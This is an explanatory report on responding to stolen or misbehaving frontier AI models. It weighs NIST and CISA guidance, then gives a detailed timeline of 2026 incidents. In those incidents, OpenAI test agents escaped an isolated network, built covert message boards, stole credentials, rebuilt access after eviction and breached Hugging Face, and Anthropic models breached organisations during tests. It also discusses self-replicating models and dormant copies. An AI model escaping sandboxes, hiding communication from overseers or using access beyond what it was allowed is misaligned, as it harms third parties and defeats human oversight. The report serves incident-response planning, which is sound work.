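# The first hours after a frontier AI model is stolen or misbehaves: containment, evidence, rollback and disclosure

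## What has to be decided when a model is stolen or misbehaves?

Incident response is the work of stopping the damage when something goes wrong with an organisation's computers, finding out what happened, repairing the systems and telling the people who need to know. Banks and hospitals have done this for decades. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also have to do it for two events that a bank does not face. Somebody may copy the model, or the model may act against what its developer intended or permitted. The second happened in July 2026, when models being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

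Plans for responding to a stolen or misbehaving model are underdeveloped. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that existing incident-response methods do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It calls for standard response procedures and for exercises that simulate a model theft. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) found that researchers have written a great deal about preventing models from escaping human control but very little about what to do if one does.

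### Weights, checkpoints and agents

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does its tasks well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model is stored as a set of files, which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated to be terabytes in size for the largest models.

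Whoever has those files can run the model without its developer. RAND estimated in 2024 that this costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. Apart from chips, a thief needs only the architecture, which describes how the weights fit together, and might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

Developers save versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A single product name may cover many checkpoints, along with other models that the company trained further from the same starting point. In an emergency, the company can go back to an old checkpoint, but one it has forgotten is a risk because it may be left running after a shutdown. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI thought it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but on 29 July its staff found one more checkpoint from that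 family still handling a little traffic.

Weights do nothing on their own. To make a product, a developer surrounds the model with other software, including standing instructions, monitoring and filters that block harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT, the product built around it, a system. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a task on its own. Because an agent can run commands on other computers, it can leave accounts, files and copied passwords on machines that its developer does not own.

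The same model can also run under different conditions. Customers get it with the full set of safeguards. Employees often use newer models before release, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect these internal models to be more capable than the public ones in most cases, sometimes with fewer restrictions. Testers deliberately switch safeguards off to find out the most a model can do, normally in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the model's effect on the outside world.

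The conditions a model runs under can greatly affect its behavior. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software in place. This is a developer's result about its own product, on one kind of task, but it fits the pattern of the year's incidents. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* noted that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had both relaxed the safeguards on the models that reached real systems. A responder therefore needs to know early which version is running and under what conditions. This also affects what a shutdown would disrupt, since halting a test delays research, while withdrawing a product cuts off everyone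 who depends on it.

### Two emergencies, and a third that combines them

In a theft, an outsider who has broken in or an insider with legitimate access copies the weights out of the company's systems, which security specialists call exfiltration. The original files stay in place and the product still works, so the only sign may be an odd volume of outgoing data. Once the transfer is complete, the company cannot recall the copy, and the filters and monitoring that surrounded the product no longer apply to it. The copied model will still have whatever caution its developer trained into the weights, but that may not last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards in openly released models as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risk after release as irreversible.

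While a stolen copy sits on one thief's server, somebody might still find it and delete it, but that chance disappears when the thief posts it online. In a 2024 report, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that had been among the best of its day, and possibly a second. It was referring to a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A company can act more easily when its model misbehaves than when it is stolen, because it still has the model and runs the machines, and can stop both. But it is less able to tell what has happened, and may not know what the model has already done. The Hacker News (2026) reported that three models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests without the company's knowledge. The earliest incident dated from April 2026. Anthropic found the incidents in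 July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and did not find an incident from January until August.

Switching a model off is less useful than it seems, because it can only prevent further actions by the model. If the model copied a password in January and is switched off in August, the password still works until its owner changes it, and the owner won't change it without knowing it was copied.

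Theft and misbehaviour coincide when a model copies its own weights out, as has happened in experiments. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, reports tests of three open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Each could break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of itself there, and the copy could then do the same to another server. The researchers followed one such chain across three hops. The weights were already public, so the experiment does not show that a frontier model could carry its own weights out of a developer's data centre. A frontier model's size should make that easier to detect, since RAND expects terabytes of data to be easier to spot on the way out. But once a model has copied itself, stopping the original is not enough, and responders have to disable every copy.

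The company can neither recall such a copy nor see what it is doing. Gruetzemacher adds that a model working against its developers may adapt to whatever they do, leaving dormant copies that restart when the restrictions are lifted. An accident tends to end when somebody breaks the connection that sustains it. In the first hours, responders may not be able to tell which they are facing. It therefore seems prudent to keep restrictions in place until they have accounted for the copies, even if they later learn that the model was only trying to get a high test score.

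### Four tasks for the same few hours

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or doing more harm before its cause is removed. Examples include disconnecting a server from the network, cancelling a password and pausing an agent. Deleting the rogue accounts and planted files afterwards is a separate step called eradication.

Forensic preservation means saving logs, system states and model versions unaltered so that investigators can reconstruct events. It can be done alongside containment. When OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal software server, they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials the same day, according to OpenAI's technical report.

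Rollback, which replaces the running model with an earlier version, is mainly a remedy for misbehaviour. It does not affect a stolen copy, but a company might still roll back after a theft if the intruder could have altered the weights.

Disclosure takes two forms. Notification is a report to a regulator or an affected party, often with a legal deadline. Public disclosure informs everyone, including the thief.

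Steps towards containment, evidence, rollback and disclosure can each be sensible alone but interfere with one another, as a hypothetical theft shows. At two in the morning, an engineer notices that a contractor's account has been sending large files to an unfamiliar address for six hours. About a third of a frontier model's weights have gone. If she cuts the connection, the thief probably has too little to run the model, but now knows that somebody is watching and may have a second account that she has not found. If she waits another hour, she might find that account and learn where the files are going, but the thief would get about another twentieth of the weights. Cutting power to the server would end the transfer but erase its working memory, which holds the intruder's running programs and perhaps the keys to other machines. A press statement that morning would give the thief a reason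 to move the files, while a private call to the company that hosts the unfamiliar address might get them frozen.

Whether to cut the connection depends on how much is left to lose. With two thirds of the weights still inside, cutting it looks right. If the last file had left before she sat down, leaving it open and watching for an hour would risk much less and might be the best chance of finding the copy.

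Suppose a company sets an agent to repair some test software overnight, and in the morning an employee finds that the agent has opened an account on a supplier's server. The employee could stop the agent in seconds, but the temporary machine it runs on would then delete itself, along with the only record of which other systems the agent accessed. Leaving it running keeps the record but risks a second intrusion. A manager wants to restore last month's checkpoint so that colleagues can keep working. That version may well do the same thing, and if a technician overwrites the current version while restoring it, nobody will be able to rerun the current version to learn why it acted as it did. The supplier doesn't know about the account. The company could warn the supplier within minutes, but it would have to admit that it cannot yet tell what the agent took.

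If the technician can freeze the machine, cut its network and save its memory before anything shuts down, the company doesn't have to choose between stopping the agent and preserving the evidence. It still has to choose between warning the supplier early with few facts and waiting until it has more.

### When it began, and when the company knew

Lawyers, investigators and victims will want to know afterwards when the company found out. The answer depends on which of four moments they mean, and these can be weeks apart: when the event began, when an alert fired, when someone understood what was happening, and when the company became "aware" in the legal sense.

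According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents began leaving one another messages in a place not meant for them on 12 May 2026 and reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Responders traced an alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Another alert fired on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence connecting its agents to the intrusion. By then, Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion on its own.

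For an investigator deciding how far back to search the logs, the incident began in May or earlier, while for Hugging Face it began on 11 July. The people who answered the June alert knew much of what the agents were doing but did not see what it meant, so a working alarm does not guarantee understanding. The date when "OpenAI" understood also depends on whose understanding counts. One team there had noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not see the significance of the messages.

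The legal tests for when a company discovered an incident may not match what its engineers remember. European data protection law, for example, treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena note all three states define identically. One branch of the definition depends on whether the model used deception against its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could know within hours that its agent had broken into a server and still be debating a week later whether that was deception. A responder's notes therefore need separate times for the first sign, the alert and each later conclusion, with the name of the person who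 reached it, because a single entry for "discovery" would not show which of these the company meant.

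## In what order does ordinary security practice act?

Security teams had to choose between stopping an intruder and preserving evidence long before there were AI models to steal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, set out a sequence of steps that later official playbooks build on. The sequence settles part of the ordering problem, but not when to cut off an intruder, and official advice on that point conflicts.

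### The NIST cycle and its 2025 revision

The August 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* divides incident response into four phases. Preparation is everything a team does beforehand, such as writing plans and setting up logging. Detection and analysis means working out whether an alert is real and how far the incident extends. The third phase moves from containment to eradication and then to recovery, when administrators restore systems from clean backups and return them to service. In the fourth phase, the team meets within several days of the incident's end to review what happened, and uses the lessons to prepare for the next one.

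Containment has a fixed place in this cycle. Rollback would come late, since restoring an earlier model is most like restoring a backup. NIST advises a team to start recording facts as soon as it suspects an incident, and to take a snapshot of an affected machine before administrators' work changes it, so collecting evidence has no phase of its own. The team notifies others once it has analysed the incident and decided how urgent it is, so by then it needs a rough idea of the scope but not a finished investigation.

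In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to the new edition, the old cycle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing work, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Improvement runs alongside all six, so a team passes on each lesson when it learns it instead of waiting for a meeting at the end.

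The revision also dropped the step-by-step detail. Nelson and colleagues argue that the details change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a single static document. They refer readers to the playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, for examples of actual steps. The superseded edition is still more useful to someone who has to make urgent decisions during an incident.

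### Choosing how to contain an incident

The 2012 guide lists six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage to resources, or theft of them
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services, including those that outsiders depend on
- the time and resources that the measure requires
- its effectiveness, since some measures contain an incident only in part
- how long it will stay in place, from an emergency fix that the team removes after four hours to a permanent solution

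NIST does not rank or weight these criteria, so a team can use the list to check that it has forgotten nothing, but not to choose between limiting damage and preserving evidence. The last criterion, how long a measure will stay in place, is easy to overlook and probably the most helpful in the first hours. A team that expects to lift a measure after four hours can justify a crude one, such as disconnecting a whole research network, which would be hard to justify for two weeks.

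The guide's main practical advice is to make these choices in advance, with a separate strategy for each major type of incident. An AI developer would need at least one for theft and one for misbehaviour, because withdrawing a product may stop a harmful model but not a thief who already has a copy.

Containment can also cause damage. NIST describes a malicious program that contacts another machine at regular intervals. Disconnecting the infected computer stops the spread, but the next contact then fails, and the program responds by overwriting or encrypting the hard drive, so the responder loses the evidence. NIST concludes that nobody should assume a disconnected machine is safe from further harm.

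### Cut the intruder off, or watch first?

In its 2012 guide, NIST favours cutting an intruder off at once over watching for a while. It calls delayed containment dangerous because the attacker could gain further access or break into other systems. An organisation that knowingly lets an intrusion continue may also be liable if the attacker uses its machines against somebody else. NIST accepts watching only when the team has moved the attacker into a sandbox, and it wants the legal department to consider the plan first. Nelson and colleagues repeat the warning about delay but leave more room for judgement, asking teams to balance a quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly.

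The case for patience is clearest in CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises teams to collect logs and other evidence first, and then to act against the intruder in ways that do not reveal the discovery. Its list of common mistakes includes acting too early to block the intruder's servers or reset passwords, which many administrators would do by instinct. New servers are cheap, so an intruder whose server is blocked will move to another, and the defenders will lose sight of the activity. The intruder probably also has several passwords, in which case resetting one warns them without locking them out. An intruder who knows they have been discovered may hide their tracks or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware.

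CISA's later advice also aims mainly to prevent partial eviction. Under its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for federal agencies, the team starts eradication only after it has accounted for every means of persistent access, sufficiently contained the activity and collected all the evidence. Intruders often have several back doors, and if the team closes them one at a time, the intruders can return to areas it has already cleaned. If an intruder reappears after eradication, CISA sends the team back to the analysis stage.

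According to the US government, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network monitoring product, and used it to enter several government agencies. For the worst-affected agencies, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) prescribed a long investigation of the scope, then a sudden and complete disconnection from the internet for three to five days. During that time, the agency would work through a list in strict order, first resetting the account behind the network's login tickets twice, and later removing known back doors, rebuilding machines and changing all the passwords. The password changes came after the rebuilding, presumably because an intruder still on a machine could read the new passwords.

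Organisations still find it hard to act in the right order. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced free software, released on 30 July 2025, for planning how to evict intruders. In CISA's press release, Jermaine Roebuck, its associate director for threat hunting, said organisations had struggled for years with the "correct sequencing of actions".

The two positions are closer than they look, because CISA also wants intruders contained. Its 2021 playbook calls containment a high priority and describes sandboxing as a job for advanced teams only. The 2020 advisory also lets the team quietly reduce what a compromised account can do without disabling it. NIST worries mostly about what the intruder will do in the meantime, while CISA worries about an eviction that fails. Which risk matters more depends on the intruder. The SolarWinds intruders may have had administrators' access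 for months in many cases, so a further week of investigation added little to the harm and greatly improved the odds of getting them out. A week would be far too long if the intruder were about to encrypt a hospital's records.

### Processes written for AI developers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was the first detailed adaptation of this work to frontier models. It proposes a four-part process for models that turn out to be dangerous after release: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The process deliberately resembles NIST's four phases but makes several decisions earlier. During preparation, the developer sets the triggers for a response, decides who has the authority to act and arranges fallbacks for customers who would lose the service. Execution then includes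 restricting the model, informing regulators, switching customers to their fallbacks and telling them why.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the order with a hypothetical case. A company raises the number of requests that users may send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that such agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company's security manager alerts the chief information security officer, and the team picks a response from an existing playbook. It restores the old limit for everyone except customers the company has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. Because these exemptions were decided in advance, the company can restrict access before it informs customers, the authorities and other companies. It lifts the limit only after several months of further work.

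The paper acknowledges two weaknesses that now matter a good deal. Automated systems can fail very quickly, and the process works only while the developer controls access to the model, so it doesn't help once someone has stolen the weights. A third weakness was harder to see in 2023. The process begins with deployment, but the models that broke into Hugging Face and into the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests were under evaluation, so a team watching customer traffic would have been monitoring the wrong activity.

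Companies were slow to fill in the details. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made in July 2023 and listed incident response after deployment among the gaps. More than a year later, Tech Policy Press (2024) found no clear, detailed plan for such incidents in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Anthropic's policy promised to develop procedures but gave no further detail. The call for standard procedures in *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the gap remained in 2026.

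An informal proposal from 2026 covers the first 72 hours and puts preserving evidence before interpreting it. In the first six hours, the developer secures the logs, records which versions of the model and its tests were involved, keeps the full sequence of inputs and outputs, and pauses access where it can. Staff write down what the model did separately from what they think it meant. Between six and 24 hours, they work through competing explanations with an outside evaluator who has access to the evidence and the standing to disagree. On the second day, experts describe what happened and public officials decide what risks society should accept. The third day is for public communication.

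Holding back on interpretation makes sense because the developer has the best access to the evidence and also the strongest motive to settle early on a convenient explanation. In 2012, NIST similarly told incident handlers to log facts and leave out opinions and conclusions. Separating facts from interpretation takes almost no effort in the first hour, and it protects the later investigation.

The timetable is less convincing, because it suits a worrying output in a laboratory better than an agent loose on other people's servers. For example, it has officials decide on the second day whether to give the maintainers of affected software the technical details of an attack. By then, the agent or anyone who had found its tools could have used the same weakness many times. Responders also have to do some interpretation early, because they can't choose which machines to isolate without guessing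 what the agent was doing. They could act on that guess and record it in the log as a guess.

### A thief fits the playbooks better than a model does

Someone copying model weights is the kind of adversary these documents assume. The thief may have several ways in and may change methods after noticing the defenders, so the advice about back doors, early snapshots and keeping response plans off the compromised network applies with little change.

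Model weights can be stolen too quickly for a team to investigate the full scope of an intrusion before acting, as CISA advised after SolarWinds. In the earlier example of the contractor's account, a third of the weights left in six hours, so the whole set would be gone in eighteen, long before such an investigation finished. The team could instead slow or block the one route on which the files are leaving while it watches the rest of the intruder's access. This is close to CISA's quiet reduction of privileges. A stalled transfer may also look more like an ordinary network fault than a disabled account would, though a careful thief will suspect both.

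Recovery is also more limited after a theft. NIST classes some incidents as "Not Recoverable", such as when someone has taken sensitive data and posted it publicly. For these, it advises launching an investigation and suggests having a more strategic team take on part of the work, warning the people affected and trying to prevent a repeat.

Misbehaviour fits ordinary security practice less well than theft does. It counts as an incident by definition, since Nelson and colleagues include violations of an organisation's own security policies, and the 2012 guide has a category for authorised users who break the rules. But every example Nelson and colleagues give involves an attacker, and CISA lists incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour among those too minor for its playbook. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim will immediately treat the event as an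 attack, while the developer, which did not intend it, could persuade itself that the emergency procedure does not apply.

The argument for watching first is much weaker when a developer's own agent misbehaves. Defenders watch an intruder because they have no other way to learn what the intruder controls. A developer owns or rents the machines its agent runs on and often has a transcript of the agent's commands, so it can stop the agent and then read the transcript. Anthropic found its incidents by going back through stored test runs. NIST's warning about liability also applies more strongly when the attack comes from the company's own system, which it could have switched off. Watching would make sense mainly where the records are poor and the agent can do no harm, which in practice means a sandbox that the responders have checked again since the incident began.

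A paused agent cannot notice that it has been discovered, but its other copies might. If fifty copies share a task and responders stop one, the others may find that a message goes unanswered or a password no longer works, and try to get around the problem as they would any other fault. CISA's concern about partial eviction therefore still applies, but the remedy is different. Defenders facing an intruder may have to wait until they know every foothold. With their own model, they can stop all the known copies at once and then search for any they missed. OpenAI's forgotten checkpoint shows why that search is needed.

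Speed is the other large difference. When a responder does not answer, NIST suggests waiting perhaps fifteen minutes before calling somebody more senior. If a hundred copies of an agent each ran one command every ten seconds, they would run 9,000 commands in that time. The first stop therefore has to be automatic, at least for agents that can reach outside systems. For ordinary incidents, Nelson and colleagues already suggest configuring security software to quarantine files, isolate a machine or halt an infected program automatically, while keeping manual control available. For an AI agent, the automatic step should pause the machine and keep its memory.

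After the SolarWinds breach, CISA told agencies not to discuss their plans on any compromised system. Engineers at an AI company may be using the misbehaving model, or a closely related one, to search logs and write repair scripts. By the same reasoning, they should switch to a different model, or work without one, until they know what went wrong.

If the agent has entered another organisation's network, the developer cannot complete the sequence alone. CISA's condition for starting eradication is that the team has accounted for every means of access, which now includes accounts and passwords on servers that only the victim can inspect. In the NIST cycle, a team notifies others after it has analysed the incident. Here the developer has to call the victim as part of containment, while it still understands very little about what happened.

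## What did OpenAI and Hugging Face do in the summer of 2026?

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case of a developer dealing with its own misbehaving models. Both companies published technical accounts with many events timed to the minute, and two outside research groups studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Those groups did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI.

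In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and relied on an isolated network to keep the models away from other people's computers. Agents got past that isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls their actions unintended. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

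### Warnings in May and June

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access, which was not alarming in itself because OpenAI gave some training experiments controlled access. More strangely, the agents had improvised a message board on an internal server meant to supply software packages, even though OpenAI had intended most agents to work alone.

Another sign from May became known only in September. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts. As early as 13 May, the agents used these accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought the agents were probing for ways in, and found no evidence that they succeeded. If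 this is right, Hugging Face had traces of the agents on its systems 59 days before the July break-in.

The alert on Saturday 27 June came from a security monitoring tool that had detected something scanning machines inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They also worked out that the agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but still advised letting the run continue.

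That advice had some justification. ExploitGym exists to make models attack software, so staff would expect its traffic to look like an attack, and the scanning was inside OpenAI's own network. But they had missed the most serious fact, that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before. Responders discovered this only on 5 July.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents brought the server down. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. (Times are in UTC.) They found an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents controlled the server. They took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. That day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw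 the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The team handled the compromise well, saving the evidence before rebuilding the server and telling the software's maker within about a day. But the rebuild did nothing about the agents' reasons for attacking it, and the agents were about to go back to the same tests. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the July message board were among the 198.

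The research model that drove most of the intrusion had also trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Some of the problem was therefore probably learned behavior stored in the model's weights, which rebuilding servers would not remove.

The next sign came at 12:56 on 6 July, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses through it. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, and that afternoon agents set up a new message board by a different route. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed work.

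### How Hugging Face responded

Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and first ran a command on one at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. In total, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face dates the start of the campaign earlier. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's forensic reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The reconstruction draws on logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base, so it includes two days of activity before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

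It is less clear when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday. Both accounts could be true if the automated system, which used a language model to sort security signals, detected something on Saturday and staff did not act on it until later. Hugging Face later listed several improvements, including that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

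The agents were hard to evict. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes them rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed one path. CISA had warned about this problem with partial eviction. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the affected machines. It also revoked and replaced the credentials the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. It analysed the agents' commands with an open-weight model on its own hardware, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

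Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after the last action in its reconstruction of the attack. It said it did not yet know which model was behind the agents or who was running them, and that it had not finished checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens. Waiting to identify the attacker would have delayed that advice by at least four days.

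### OpenAI's response from 17 to 21 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face's post had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and a framework that appeared to come from security research. OpenAI had been running a security test with large numbers of agents in sandboxes, and some of those agents had taken over an internal server less than two weeks earlier. Nothing in either company's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI connected the post to the test that day.

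Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, five in the morning in San Francisco, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the software server. At 14:43, agents stole more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

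In a separate run that day, a different internal model found signing keys and other material that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to make itself an administrator again. OpenAI had not cleaned up after the earlier agents because it did not yet know that they had compromised the rebuilt server on 13 July. Stopping only the model that caused the original trouble would not have been enough.

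During the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents were using for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and temporarily cut off all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes.

The discovery about Hugging Face came from files that OpenAI had preserved. Its investigators had traced some of the agents' files to a public account on a storage platform belonging to another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Leaving stolen material in public was a risk, so OpenAI set up a controlled process to preserve the files and then remove them. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files.

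OpenAI called Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had deleted the public files as soon as it found them, it would have contained one risk but might have lost the evidence that identified the victim.

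OpenAI (2026) published its preliminary findings on 21 July, while both companies were still investigating. A week later it added that the more capable of the two models, which it had described as "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The original announcement therefore did not cover everyone affected, but Hugging Face already had what it needed to investigate further.

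### Locking down the model

OpenAI dealt with the test before the model. By 23 July, staff had locked down the weights and reported that all work with the family of research models had been shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model behind the intrusion and of models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was still running by then, though it may have been the derived models. On 29 July, staff found a leftover checkpoint, which shows that the shutdown was less complete than staff had first reported.

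This order was reasonable because the immediate danger came from agents with live connections and stolen credentials. Once responders had cut the network, they could wait a few days to deal with the weights in storage. The delay would have been harder to defend if researchers had still been running the same model elsewhere with internet access.

### How long each step took

The two companies' timestamps give the following intervals, rounded except where hours matter.

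| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym, 19 July | 22 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely, 20 July | 23 days |
| OpenAI opens an incident over the outage, 5 July | Tests resume, 7 July | 2 days |
| New message board, 8 July | First command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 3 days |
| First command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
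| First command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 10 days |
| Last recorded action in the intrusion, 13 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 2 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | OpenAI shuts down the leftover checkpoint, 29 July | 9 days |

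OpenAI went public two days after an alert and ten days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers, and either is a fair measure of the delay. For almost all of the time between those two starting points, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. It told Hugging Face the same day it found out and the public the next day, which is fast for a corporate disclosure.

The 23-day figure is slightly misleading because the outage and the rebuild interrupted the tests until 7 July. A better measure of OpenAI's lost opportunity to prevent the intrusion may be the 14 days between the June alert, when its security staff first looked into the agents' behaviour, and the first command at Hugging Face.

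OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the break-in at Hugging Face also began on one. There is no evidence that the agents deliberately acted on weekends, but when a test runs all weekend, someone with the authority to stop it needs to be available throughout.

### Who discovered the connection?

OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence comes right after an account of how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, so many readers probably took it to mean that OpenAI had caught the intrusion. Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company had not noticed until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI. In Calcalist's version of the Reuters account, two people familiar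 with the matter said OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July.

According to Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's detailed report of 26 August mostly supports the Reuters chronology. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, took its main finding to be that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

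The August report also supports a narrower reading of OpenAI's original sentence. OpenAI's own monitoring did raise the alert on 19 July, and nothing then linked the alert to Hugging Face. But the alert was for an attack on OpenAI's network, which the company describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating something else.

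Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to describe how the company learned it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that this had already happened. OpenAI had supplied the credentials and the storage account, and Hugging Face recognised them from its own investigation.

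Both companies seem to deserve credit for finding the connection, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI did and OpenAI was first to ask the question that identified the source. It is doubtful that Hugging Face's post prompted OpenAI's discovery, because the post led only to the customer enquiry of 17 July. The later call would probably have exposed the link even if Hugging Face had published nothing, provided that its staff and OpenAI shared their findings.

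The dispute has legal as well as reputational consequences. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August and that attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators will want to know which employees understood what, and when, and a sentence that blurs two different discoveries does not help the company tell them.

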